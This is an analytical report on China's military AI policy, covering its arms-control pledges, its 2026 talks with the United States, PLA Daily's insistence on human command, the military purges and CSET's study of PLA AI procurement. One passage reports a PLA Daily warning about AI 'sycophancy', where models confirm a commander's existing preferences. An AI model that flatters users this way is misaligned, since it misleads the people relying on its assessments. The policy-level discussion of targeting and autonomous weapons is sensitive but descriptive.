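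The paper's other assurances leave China similar leeway. China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", according to the paper, but it is also modernizing its forces in line with global military trends, which include its competitors' use of AI. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, makes a comparable point about nuclear forces. China promises in its paper to keep them at the minimum that national security requires, while US intelligence alleges that it has put intercontinental missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. Both claims can be true because China alone decides what the minimum is.

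On March 11, 2026, the defense ministry again called for "human primacy" in military AI, after a reporter asked about accounts that the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted military use of American companies' AI and that US forces had used AI extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran. In Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson, Jiang Bin, criticized "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and repeated that relevant weapons must stay under human control. Jiang also objected to letting AI "excessively affect war decisions", which extends the concern to decision-support systems. Most of China's other statements do not mention these systems. Jiang did not explain how much influence would be excessive, and a remark to the press does not bind the PLA.

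*PLA Watch #18*, an Asia Society newsletter (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026), calls this criticism hypocritical because the PLA is also developing AI for warfare and will almost certainly use it. The charge is only partly fair. Jiang condemned only the unrestricted use of military AI, and the newsletter itself finds that PLA articles calling for more autonomy also call for human supervision. However, Jiang did not name any restriction that the PLA observes, which would have been an easy way to answer the charge in advance.

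### The summits on responsible military AI

China has been reluctant to endorse declarations on military AI that other governments sponsor. The main forum for these declarations is the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which are held outside the United Nations and produce non-binding texts. China endorsed the first text, a general call to action issued in The Hague in February 2023. It declined to endorse the "blueprint" from the Seoul summit in September 2024 and, like the United States, the declaration from the summit in Spain in February 2026.

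Yuan cites analysts who think Beijing wants as much flexibility as possible to pursue military AI and compete with the United States. The declarations are not binding, so endorsing them would not have legally restricted China, but other governments could have quoted them against it.

The white paper suggests a more principled reason, though it does not name the summits. It says the United Nations should be at the center of rule-making for new technologies and that rules written by "certain country blocs" cannot replace universal ones. This fits China's preference for the CCW. But this reason cannot be the whole explanation, because China endorsed the text of the 2023 summit, which was also held outside the United Nations.

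### The 2026 talks with the United States

Xi made a state visit to Washington in late September 2026. Days earlier, China and the United States had discussed AI during trade consultations, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the visit had resulted in a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with a round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

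ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. They match closely, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The passages on the dialogue and the channel commit the two countries only to talk and do not mention weapons.

The channel might still be useful for military AI. If a Chinese uncrewed boat rammed an American ship because of a software fault, Chinese officers would want to explain the fault before the United States retaliated. But the announcement does not define "incident", and the two governments may have had cyberattacks or civilian accidents in mind.

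Xi and President Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing at least two different rules. The first is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The second covers only "major" military actions, for which AI must not be autonomous. Bessent then said the agreement meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

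The last version would let thousands of drones choose their own targets during an invasion, because the general who ordered it would be a human involved in launching a major operation. It might not cover a single drone strike, which might not count as major. "Involved" is also weaker than "decides", because an operator who only watches a screen is involved.

No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China's 2022 CCW paper used the same phrase for acceptable autonomous weapons, which may attack by themselves as long as people can suspend them. The two governments may therefore have left Shenzhen with different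 ideas of what they had agreed. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither has explained how the understanding would work.

### Diplomacy or a shared interest

These statements could be mainly diplomacy aimed at Washington. The March 2026 remarks responded to a question about American conduct, and the white paper repeatedly blames "a certain country" for the arms race. The Lima pledge required no change from China if, as Sullivan said, it had no plan to give AI control of nuclear weapons. China has also declined most chances to commit to more detailed texts.

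Other evidence suggests that China shares some of the concern. Many of the warnings about AI in nuclear command that Yuan collects come from Chinese-language journals, whose readers are mostly Chinese, so they are hard to explain as messages to the United States. The history of the Lima pledge also offers some support. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, mentions earlier reports that the United States had been pushing a reluctant China toward such an agreement, and notes that China put the pledge at the end of the main body of its account. If China had seen the pledge as free publicity, it probably would not have needed pushing and would have given the pledge more prominence. This is only modest evidence, because China may have held back for some other reason, perhaps to keep a bargaining chip.

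A shared interest better explains the pledge on the nuclear decision itself, since neither leader gains anything from a machine that could start a nuclear war without them. This reasoning does not extend to conventional weapons, because attacking faster may win a battle and an army can survive a mistaken strike. China's promises about those weapons are also much vaguer, and it is harder to find anything the PLA would have to give up to keep them, so diplomacy probably explains more of them.

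### What checking would require

Even the nuclear pledge would be very difficult to verify. Inspectors would have to establish that sensor data could not lead to a launch order without a person's decision. They would need access to launch procedures and software that are among both countries' most closely guarded secrets, and engineers could change the software after the inspectors left.

China accepts intrusive inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The white paper reports 701 on-site inspections in China by the end of 2024, which it says is more than any other member has received. Those inspectors have a treaty right to enter, and they can measure stocks and take samples. On nuclear weapons, by contrast, the white paper says that transparency should be voluntary and that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most. That amounts to offering more statements like those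 China has already made. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) notes that the document may disappoint readers who hoped for more detail about China's arsenal and strategic thinking.

Smaller steps may be more realistic. China already notifies some countries of ballistic missile launches, and did so before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Yuan reports that experts from the five recognized nuclear powers have recommended a general declaration on keeping a human in the loop, though as of May 2026 the five governments had not agreed on one.

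The United States and China could also exchange written answers to a few narrow questions. Must sensors of different kinds agree before a missile warning reaches the leadership? Does an officer check the warning first? Who may authorize a conventional weapon to attack without further approval, and does that authority lapse when the communications link fails? Neither side could fully verify the other's answers, but because the answers would be specific, evidence such as a leaked manual or a procurement notice could show them to be false.

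## What the army's newspaper says about AI and commanders

Writers in *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, have insisted for years that AI will assist commanders and never replace them. China's own officers read the newspaper, whereas its promises in Geneva and Lima were to foreign governments. Nothing appears in the newspaper without authorization, so its articles are good evidence of the position the PLA has chosen to repeat to its own people, but not of what individual officers think.

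### Lim's count

Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles that PLA Daily published between January 2018 and June 2026. Lim used Chinese keywords to find about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control, then sorted these by theme using combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human commander the final decision, or the responsibility for it, in phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". Because nobody assigned the categories by hand, the counts show how often writers used certain language and are not based on a close reading of each article.

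By this method, 45 articles affirmed the commander's final authority in 2018 and 153 did in 2025. The number of articles that mentioned AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share that affirmed the commander's final authority grew from about 4.7 percent to about 6.1 percent.

This share rose slightly, whereas it would have fallen if enthusiasm for AI had been crowding out reminders about human authority. Most of the rise may be because PLA Daily discusses AI and command much more than it used to. Lim also reports that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, while those affirming the commander's authority grew 3.4 times. The reminder therefore became only slightly more common in articles where the question of who decides was likely to come up.

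About 94 percent of the AI articles in 2025 did not contain the reminder. Its absence is not a sign of dissent, because an article about repairing drones, for example, has no reason to discuss who authorizes an attack. The search could also misclassify articles. If a writer complained that having a human in the loop takes too much time, the article might count as an affirmation because it contains the phrase. An article that defended the commander's role in unusual words might not count at all.

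A bigger problem is that the total combines phrases with different meanings. PLA Daily's writers distinguish between humans in, on and out of the loop, and describe commanders who delegate limited autonomy but can still intervene. China's 2022 paper in Geneva also accepts this kind of supervised autonomy. The total could have risen even if the newspaper had shifted from favoring a human in the loop to favoring one on the loop, so separate counts of the two phrases would be more informative.

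A commander is also not the same person as an operator. A brigade commander can make the final decision about an operation without approving any individual attack. The writers' main argument, that only a human can bear the risks and responsibility of war, does not rule this out. Under that argument, as under the white paper's "ultimate responsibility", somebody must answer for an attack but need not have seen the target.

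### What Chinese military writers worry about

Chinese specialists also have a practical reason to keep people involved, because many doubt the technology is good enough. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. People at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, and defense industry engineers and researchers wrote another 16. The specialists worried about hacking, losing communications in an intense war, how the PLA collects and manages data, and weak testing standards. Many feared that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on its own side.

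Bresnick thinks these authors are unlikely to have deliberately misdescribed the technology, because they were writing for other Chinese specialists. They may still have been cautious, since open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick also treated a recommendation to develop a technology as a sign that the author thought the PLA needed it. The study cannot establish whether the authors were right about the PLA's problems, and many authors probably had no access to the PLA's most secret projects.

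About 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily printed in 2023 show the same mixture of hope and doubt. The writers expected AI to transform situational awareness, decision-making, unmanned weapons and cognitive domain operations, the PLA's term for shaping what opponents and populations perceive, believe and decide. They also worried about biased data, malfunctions, enemy tampering, legal and ethical problems, unintended escalation and loss of human control.

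Loss of control would worry a commander regardless of any promises China has made, because a drone that ignores its orders might attack the commander's own troops. This reason for caution depends on the software being unreliable, so fewer officers will find it convincing as the software improves. Better software will not change the strength of the argument about responsibility.

More recent articles are quite technical. Lim found about 340 articles that connect AI with the quality or management of data, including nine from 2018, 77 from 2025 and 71 from the first six months of 2026. Some warn that a model trained on skewed data may direct fire at secondary targets. Others describe a "high score, low ability" trap, in which a system trained on narrow data does well in an evaluation but isn't much use.

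In June 2026, PLA Daily published an article on AI "sycophancy", the tendency of models to give users the answers they want. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the article blamed training methods and human feedback, and warned that sycophancy could confirm choices a commander had already made. Suppose a general favors landing on a northern beach and asks the software for an assessment. The assessment plays down the minefield and leaves out the southern beach. The general still makes the final decision, as the newspaper says a commander should, but the assessment has only confirmed the general's existing preference.

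### The purges of 2023 to 2026

Human authority is a better safeguard when the commander has enough experience to notice a bad recommendation. Since about 2023 Xi has removed many of the PLA's most experienced commanders. For *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (2026), Lin, Hart and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, built a database of purged generals and lieutenant generals. By February 2026 they had found 36 officers officially purged since 2022, and 65 more who were missing or possibly purged. These 65 cases are less certain because Lin and colleagues infer a possible purge from an officer's absence from important meetings. One theater commander went missing, reappeared, and then lost the post.

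Sixty-one percent of the officers in the database who were still serving when they fell from power came from the operational track, which trains and commands forces. Most of the others were political commissars, who work beside commanders to keep the PLA loyal to the Party. Only 11 of 52 key positions had a permanent holder, and acting officers filled another 23.

The most senior officers purged in 2026 were Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. The defense ministry announced investigations of both in January, and the Party leadership expelled them in September. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) lists the charges, which include disloyalty, forming cliques and taking huge bribes. Lim calls them the last two men at the top with substantial operational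 experience. The only general left on the commission, Zhang Shengmin, made his career in discipline inspection.

Lim argued in August that Xi could refill the commission at a single meeting of the Party's Central Committee, and that he had not done so because he was willing to tolerate the damage. The committee met in October and promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, but five of the commission's seven seats remained empty, as Loo reported in *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (2026). This supports Lim's interpretation, though Xi may also be waiting for the Party congress in the second half of 2027.

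Vacancies at lower levels have begun to fill. By August, newly promoted full generals had taken over key commands, although CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) notes that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts. The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reports that observers identified the new theater commanders from insignia and seating at the October meeting. The February vacancy figures are therefore out of date, but the new commanders have had little time in their jobs.

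### Whether distrust favors machines

CSET researchers Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul write that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and fear it will be overmatched in a fast-moving conflict. They think the PLA may therefore be tempted to use decision-support systems "as alternatives to its weak, inexperienced officer corps." Their *Foreign Affairs* article, *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), draws on thousands of PLA purchase requests.

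This argument covers two defects, inexperience and disloyalty. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and FPRI (2025), an American think tank, describes how China has turned to wargaming software and predictive models as a substitute for combat experience. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that if corruption persists in the high ranks, the leadership could seek AI command tools to get around officers it suspects. Good advice might make up for inexperience, but a disloyal general can ignore it, so leaders would need software that issues orders itself or lets them monitor the general.

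The same distrust can also support the opposite conclusion, that leaders who worry about losing control of their generals have little reason to let a machine decide. Their precautions against generals may also slow down decisions made with AI. The American analyst Larry Wortzel told The Washington Times (2025) that giving commissars equal authority with commanders "may hinder rapid AI decision making". Kania's 2018 judgment that the PLA is reluctant to trust even human subordinates with much freedom supports this view.

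The purges are strong evidence that Xi distrusts senior officers, but that distrust is a premise of both arguments, so it is not a reason to prefer either one. China announced in 2019 that intelligent warfare was on the horizon, about four years before the current round of purges, which suggests that distrust of the present generals did not start the turn to AI. The purges may have increased demand for particular tools since then.

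Planning software is the most likely candidate. According to Lin and colleagues, in 2024 the PLA began large exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of the events that prompted them. In 2025, after the purges had reached the Eastern Theater Command, it took 19 days in April and 12 in December. Exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six, and the complex ones involving several services stopped. Smaller daily operations largely continued. Lin and colleagues think the purges probably contributed, though politics could also explain some of the delay. If they are right, the PLA is now less able to do the kind of joint planning that decision-support systems are supposed to make easier.

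So far, however, Xi has replaced generals with other generals, many of them in an acting capacity. There is no public sign that software has taken over a commander's powers, except in the case of an AI commander that researchers have confined to a laboratory. Lim adds that PLA Daily's articles give almost no support to replacing commanders with machines. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a newspaper for officers would be unlikely to announce that the leadership planned to replace them. But the articles do show that if Xi wants to make that change, he will be going against a principle the PLA has repeated since at least 2018.

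The rule on final authority complicates both arguments. Under the "chairman responsibility system", Xi claims the right to make all military decisions. *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges* (Saunders, 2026) argues that Xi nevertheless used to respect many of the PLA's institutional interests, and that the latest purges call this restraint into question. The authorities accused Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli of "seriously trampling on" the system (Snape, *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge*). Since January 1, 2026, failing to implement it has explicitly been a disciplinary violation, according to *Chinese military issues new rules to ‘prioritise strict political discipline’* (The Star, 2025).

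A system that reserves final decisions for Xi is hard to reconcile with a machine that could start a war, but it could easily accommodate one that serves him. Software that gathered reports from every theater and drafted orders for his approval would strengthen his authority and weaken every commander below him. He might even prefer a drone that attacks within fixed limits to a colonel with the same freedom, because the drone cannot take bribes or join a clique. But he would have to trust the engineers who wrote its software and the officers who set its limits.

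Distrust therefore gives China's leaders good reason both to buy software that advises and monitors officers and to keep humans in charge of strategic decisions. It does not determine whether a drone would be allowed to attack after losing contact with its operator.

### Drone war and the chain of command

Some PLA writers think the PLA's current process for human approval is too slow. Since July 30, 2026, PLA Daily has run at least four articles about giving frontline commanders more freedom to act, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). The first called mission command the basic mode of distributed operations. Under mission command, a superior sets the objective and leaves the method to subordinates. In October, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin wrote that forces in recent conflicts had missed opportunities because troops had to seek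 approval "level by level" before striking. They proposed that a frontline unit's authority widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterward.

On November 2, Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of the Air Force Research Institute described Delta, a Ukrainian system that gives frontline units shared data about targets. They wrote that troops can hit a target without further approval if it lies inside their assigned area and a superior has already delegated the authority. They argued that "time has become a scarcer tactical resource than firepower." The article ran on the newspaper's foreign-military page, so it does not describe PLA practice, although writing about foreign armies can be a safe way to criticize one's own.

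These authors want to give people more authority. Yet the rule they describe for Ukrainian troops would also suit a drone, which could be assigned an area and given authority in advance. The officer who drew a box on a map for the hypothetical swarm followed much the same rule. Unlike a drone, a soldier inside the box can still decide that a particular target is a mistake.

Giving junior officers more freedom is the simplest way to save time, but probably the option a suspicious leadership likes least. Software could instead pass requests up the chain faster, which would keep decisions with senior officers but give them less time for each one. Weapons that need no approval would remove the delay altogether. Shi and Zhao insist that strategic and campaign-level operations stay under centralized command. Their limit does not apply to tactical strikes, where an army would be most likely to use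 small attack drones.

### Control by the commander and control by the Party

Lim finds that PLA Daily defends human command mostly in operational terms. Its references to commanders and the battlefield outnumber those to Party control by well over 20 to one. But Lim warns against reading much into this ratio, because professional and political authority overlap in the PLA. A Party committee oversees major decisions in each unit, and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. An article about the commander's duty in battle may also be a discreet defense of officers against political interference.

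The commander's control and the Party's control need to be separated when asking who decides when a weapon kills. The commander has control when an officer who understands the situation can refuse or stop an attack, while the Party has control when the forces do what the leadership wants. Suppose headquarters orders a strike on a port, planning software assigns a missile to a warehouse there, and a major at the launch site learns that families are sheltering inside. If the major can cancel the launch, the commander has control, though headquarters may see only disobedience. If the major can't, the missile kills people nobody decided to kill, even though the Party still has control of its forces.

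The disciplinary rules of January 2026 explicitly make it a violation not to comply with the commission's orders. Every army punishes disobedience, but an officer who has watched so many superiors disappear has more reason than usual to let a doubtful strike go ahead. The purges can therefore weaken human control by making it more dangerous to refuse, even if no machine is given more power.

The Party's control over the army is not complete either. China Leadership Monitor says the Party's "absolute leadership" of the army remains elusive even for Xi. Jamestown Foundation's *CMC Reshapes PLA Political Work System* judges that Xi has probably lost trust in senior political officers too, because they failed to correct long-standing bad habits in the PLA. If he can't rely on commissars to supervise commanders, software that reports on both would be attractive to him.

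### False reports and decision software

Such software would often depend on reports from the officers it was supposed to check. Lim argues that the purges make those officers afraid to report bad news, and that their false reports corrupt the decision-support systems that use them.

Suppose a missile brigade has 30 launchers, of which 18 work. Its commander, who has seen two predecessors vanish, reports that 28 do. Planning software compares a plan that needs 24 launchers with a weaker one that needs 15. By the reported figure the brigade can carry out either, so the software recommends the stronger plan, and a general approves it. When the order comes, the brigade is six working launchers short. A human made the decision, but the general lacked accurate information, and the software's confident presentation made the error harder to see.

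False reports can also do harm earlier, when engineers train the software. If a unit knows about a surprise drill in advance and records that it was ready in ten minutes, a model trained on that record will predict ten minutes in war. Collecting more records would not help if most units exaggerate, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out in a large sample as random errors tend to.

There is good evidence that China's leaders consider false reporting a problem. General He Weidong, a vice chairman of the commission who was later purged, called for a crackdown on "fake combat capabilities". Analysts quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese general calls for crackdown on ‘fake combat capabilities’ in the military* thought he could have meant flawed equipment or deception during training. The rules that took effect in 2026 also warn against fabricated training results. Lim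 found the phrase "data fabrication" in PLA Daily six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026.

It is less certain that the purges have made the problem worse. The authorities punish fabrication too, so a frightened officer also has a reason to be honest. But a report that a third of the launchers are broken gets attention at once, while a false report may go unnoticed until an inspection or a war, so officers have more reason to lie. Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt, a China scholar at the University of Zurich, sees the same tendency among Party officials in general. Mittelstaedt told Loo that discipline encourages them to work visibly, including by "reporting the numbers the superiors want". Software might catch some of the lies by comparing readiness reports with fuel use or repair records, as long as nobody had falsified those too.

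Lim looked for PLA Daily articles linking political pressure to misreport with bad data for military AI, and found none. The newspaper discusses biased data and false reporting, but separately. The article on sycophancy, for example, warns that a machine may tell a commander what he wants to hear and blames the way engineers train it, but a frightened staff officer may also mislead him this way. Lim suggests that PLA writers may not have noticed the connection, or may be unable to publish it because doing so would mean blaming Xi's own campaign. Published articles cannot show which explanation is right, and the PLA may discuss the problem in classified documents.

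Lim expects this kind of corruption to do much less damage to targeting, image recognition and undersea tracking, because these rely mainly on sensors. A camera records the same truck even if the local commander is afraid of Xi. But people still label many of the images the software learns from and report its test results. A team under orders to reach 95 percent accuracy could leave photographs taken in fog out of the test. The software would then misidentify vehicles more often than its results suggest, and an operator with a few seconds to approve a strike would have little besides those results to judge it by.

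## What the Chinese military asks companies to build

PLA Daily's articles show what the PLA wants its officers to think about AI. Its purchase requests are more practical because they have to describe the work companies will bid on. In a study published in February 2026, researchers at CSET examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They found that the PLA was looking for software to collect, combine and interpret information in every domain of war. They do not report any requests that specify whether a person must approve an attack.

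### How CSET found and read the requests

The documents include procurement announcements, early notices of what a unit intends to buy, requests for price quotes and open tenders. To find the AI-related documents in a larger collection, the researchers searched for Chinese keywords and used OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1-mini to classify documents against a written definition. The model also translated the requests into English. The researchers then read a large subset themselves, referring back to the Chinese text.

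CSET's broad definition of AI-related requests covers software and hardware that may involve AI, as well as the collection, processing and labeling of data. An order for disks to store ocean measurements can therefore count as one of the 9,000 requests. CSET found no requests for major weapons systems. The collection contains no classified documents, and the study largely leaves out robots, autonomous vehicles, chips and satellites, which CSET reserved for later papers.

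CSET does not say how many requests concern submarines, jamming or any other task. Some requests were too brief to classify, and others combined several tasks. For example, a program that uses satellite images and sonar to follow ships could fall under sea, space or targeting. Leaving out the numbers was probably the honest choice, but without them readers can't tell whether a striking example is typical. They have only the researchers' remarks about where requests seemed to cluster.

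Readers can't look up the original requests either, because they are no longer online and CSET quotes them without identifying them due to their sensitivity. Other researchers have found similar documents, though. *GPU Procurement Report* (Costello, 2026) analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found that many notices naming Nvidia chips had appeared on official military procurement channels. This makes it more plausible that the PLA publishes such requests, but it does not confirm CSET's examples.

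### Small budgets and short deadlines

Most of the requests have fairly small budgets, and many require the supplier to finish within three to six months. CSET infers that the PLA is trying out prototypes, expects little from each one and wants to learn quickly which are worth pursuing. That is plausible, because six months is enough to adapt a commercial image-recognition program to radar pictures, but not to design a missile, test it and train its crews. Some small, quick orders may instead be routine purchases, since a unit that buys ordinary servers or cameras also expects them within months.

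If CSET is right, many of these requests come at an early stage, when the PLA may not have decided how it would use the product. A laboratory can order a program that recognizes tanks without deciding who would approve an attack on one.

The PLA is open to new suppliers, but many of its requests require bidders to have operated for at least three years. It has made exceptions, and has asked for models from DeepSeek, an AI company founded in 2023.

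### Who wins the contracts

CSET's earlier study covered 2,857 contract awards from the same two years. McFaul and colleagues found a value in 2,090 of the notices, for a total of $535.5 million, or about $256,000 per contract on average. A Washington consultancy estimated that the PLA spent $158 billion on procurement in 2024, according to *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026). The public AI contracts with a listed value come to less than 0.2 percent of that in an average year. The PLA must be paying for most of its weapons, and presumably for much of the AI inside them, in ways that these notices do not show.

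Of the 338 organizations that won more than one contract, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, worth about $170,000 on average, compared with $747,000 for state-owned firms. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group won 90 contracts, and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92. The most successful company without declared state ownership, iFlytek Digital, won 20, including one for a decision-support system.

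Awards grew about 20 percent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. CSET collected the awards and the 9,000 requests separately and does not match each request with its outcome, so dividing one total by the other would not give the share of requests that succeeded.

A few contract titles suggest that the PLA is interested in how people and software share decisions. Northwestern Polytechnical University won about $167,000 to develop a "Multimodal Human-Machine Integrated Intelligent Decision Control System". Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract to analyze uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error. Software that measures its own uncertainty could refer doubtful cases to an operator, or it could use the measurement to decide when to act without one. The titles don't show which use the PLA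 intended.

### Forecasts and plans for commanders

Some of the requested decision-support systems would serve leaders far from any battlefield. CSET describes plans to gather news, social media posts and business data to predict social unrest, political tension and natural disasters. One system would tabulate when, where and how certain kinds of events happened and predict what would come next. At least one would help commanders plan a response to major events in China or abroad.

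Suppose an American aircraft carrier leaves port in Japan early to avoid a typhoon. A forecasting program trained on past crises gives an 80 percent chance that the carrier is heading for Taiwan, and a general puts missile crews on alert. The general made the decision, but nobody on the staff could easily have checked the forecast. CSET worries about this kind of misunderstanding, and suggests that the United States may have to rethink how it sends signals to China if Chinese leaders start relying on software to interpret them.

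Other requests are closer to combat. The PLA asked for a "collaborative tactical cloud", a shared network that would support fire and reconnaissance across several domains with very little delay. It also wanted software to automatically match intelligence from different sources by target location, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once. CSET notes that such systems can quickly pass information from a sensor to a weapon and coordinate missile attacks.

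A fast network still allows human approval, but if a picture of the target arrives in a tenth of a second, the minute an officer takes to decide becomes the longest delay in the process.

### Six steps from finding a target to assessing the damage

CSET sorts the PLA's requests by the six targeting steps in American military doctrine. The table applies these steps to an imaginary attack on a destroyer.

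| Step | The attack on the destroyer | Related PLA requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find | A satellite radar image shows a bright spot at sea | Software to strengthen faint signals and remove background clutter |
| Fix | Software identifies the spot as a destroyer and calculates its position | Recognition of objects in satellite, video and sonar data |
| Track | Drones and later satellites follow the ship | Combining video from several viewpoints to plot a target's path |
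| Select weapon and timing | An officer or a program chooses a missile and a moment | No clear example, though the tactical cloud could support this step |
| Engage | The missile launches, flies to the area and strikes | Better homing for torpedoes, and help for missiles in telling targets from clutter |
| Assess | A drone films the damage | An airborne platform for assessing damage, and software to measure it from drone images |

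Most of the targeting requests are for finding, fixing and tracking targets, and a few are for assessing damage. The requests for better torpedoes and missiles are exceptions, and they matter for human control because they affect what a weapon does after launch.

### Ships and submarines

The PLA is particularly interested in the sea. Software needs a baseline of normal traffic to detect unusual ships, so the PLA repeatedly asked for analysis of the Automatic Identification System, through which most vessels broadcast their position, course and speed. The software could then flag a ship that stops broadcasting or leaves the usual routes. Other requests were for systems that combine data from many kinds of sensors to track surface ships.

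Submarines are harder to find. Navies mostly listen for them, but sound bends as it passes through water of varying temperature and salinity, and a submarine can hide beneath the boundary between warm and cold layers. Predictions of underwater temperature, maps of salinity and records of the ocean's background noise would therefore help a military detect them. The PLA asked for all three, as well as AI that recognizes targets from sonar data and three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. One proposed system would use satellite measurements of sea-surface height and temperature to analyze underwater conditions worldwide.

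The same data would help fishing fleets and weather forecasters. CSET reasonably assumes a military or security purpose because the customer is the PLA, although navies also need such data to avoid storms. CSET links the undersea requests to China's concern about American submarines, which are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could be important in a war over Taiwan.

At sea, the separate tasks of finding a submarine and sinking it can overlap. A torpedo with better homing can search for its target after launch, when the crew may have no way to correct it.

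### Land targets and camouflage

On land, most requests are for software that combines data from satellites, aircraft and other platforms to recognize and follow targets. A camouflage net may hide a tank from a camera but not from radar, and a warm engine may show up in an infrared image. If the sensors make different mistakes, combining their data produces a more reliable result.

The sensors can still all make the same mistake. A tractor under a tarpaulin is also large, metal and warm, so three sensors may measure those properties correctly without detecting that it belongs to a farmer. The problem is worse with people. In one request, the PLA asked for better recognition of camouflaged personnel. Software might find a soldier hiding in a hedge but be unable to tell whether the soldier is preparing an ambush, or is wounded or trying to surrender and therefore protected by the law of war.

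CSET also found requests for drone-mounted laser equipment that could supply high-definition video and illuminate a target for a missile. A person could watch the video and decide where to point the laser, or software could do both.

### Satellites and the word for "target"

The PLA asked for software to calculate satellites' orbits, determine which way they are facing and detect unusual movements. It also wanted to observe higher satellites from low orbits and predict what foreign satellites can do. All of this would help in attacking a satellite, and much of it would also help in avoiding a collision or knowing when an American satellite is overhead.

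CSET is cautious about these requests, which were shorter and less detailed than the rest. Some of the algorithms may be ordinary orbital mechanics with no AI. The language is also ambiguous, because the Chinese word *mubiao* (目标) can mean either a target for attack or an object. One of CSET's two studies translates the phrase 目标检测 as "target detection", and the other translates it as "object detection", a standard computer vision term for locating things of any kind in a picture.

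This ambiguity affects more than the space requests. CSET separated targeting from general surveillance partly by checking whether a request explicitly mentioned a target, so some of the requests in the first three steps may have less to do with attacks than their English translations suggest.

### Jamming and cyber defense

For electronic warfare, the PLA asked for AI to find and connect enemy transmissions, tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications, and a library of interference algorithms. It also wanted algorithms to counter enemy jamming and networks to carry data within mixed groups of uncrewed vehicles.

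Jam-resistant radio links could do more for human control than many official statements. If the link to the officer who launched the hypothetical swarm survived the jamming, the officer could still recall the drones. However, the links between the drones might also survive, which would help the swarm keep fighting as a group even if it lost contact with the officer. An earlier study, CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, suggested that the PLA may instead deal with its vulnerable networks by putting AI on the machines themselves, so that they can operate partly or fully on their own. The 2026 study shows PLA interest in better links, but it mostly leaves out the vehicles that would carry this AI.

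The cyber requests range from routine maintenance to aggressive defense. One platform would hunt for intruders, lure them into decoy systems called honeypots and trace them to their origin. Another request, for tests of encryption methods, mentioned MISTY, which CSET takes to be MISTY1, a standard the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. CSET suggests the PLA may want to read old intercepted messages as well as current ones, though the PLA may also have wanted to test its own security.

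Later requests are more openly offensive. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March 2025 notice from a military unit in Anhui Province. The unit wanted a cyber range (a simulated network for practice) that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". A November 2026 report by two US House committees drew on similar procurement records. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) presents that report as evidence that the PLA is already "actively using" such models in training. The procurement records described in the article support the weaker claim that the PLA sought the equipment to run the models.

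### Robots and uncrewed vehicles

CSET's promised papers on robots and autonomous vehicles would probably give more detail about who decides to fire, but none of them is among the newest titles on CSET's *Reports* page, which run to September 2026. McFaul and Bresnick's April update mentions a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command a cluster of uncrewed vehicles. They describe the request only briefly and don't specify whether the vehicles would carry weapons or what an operator would have to approve.

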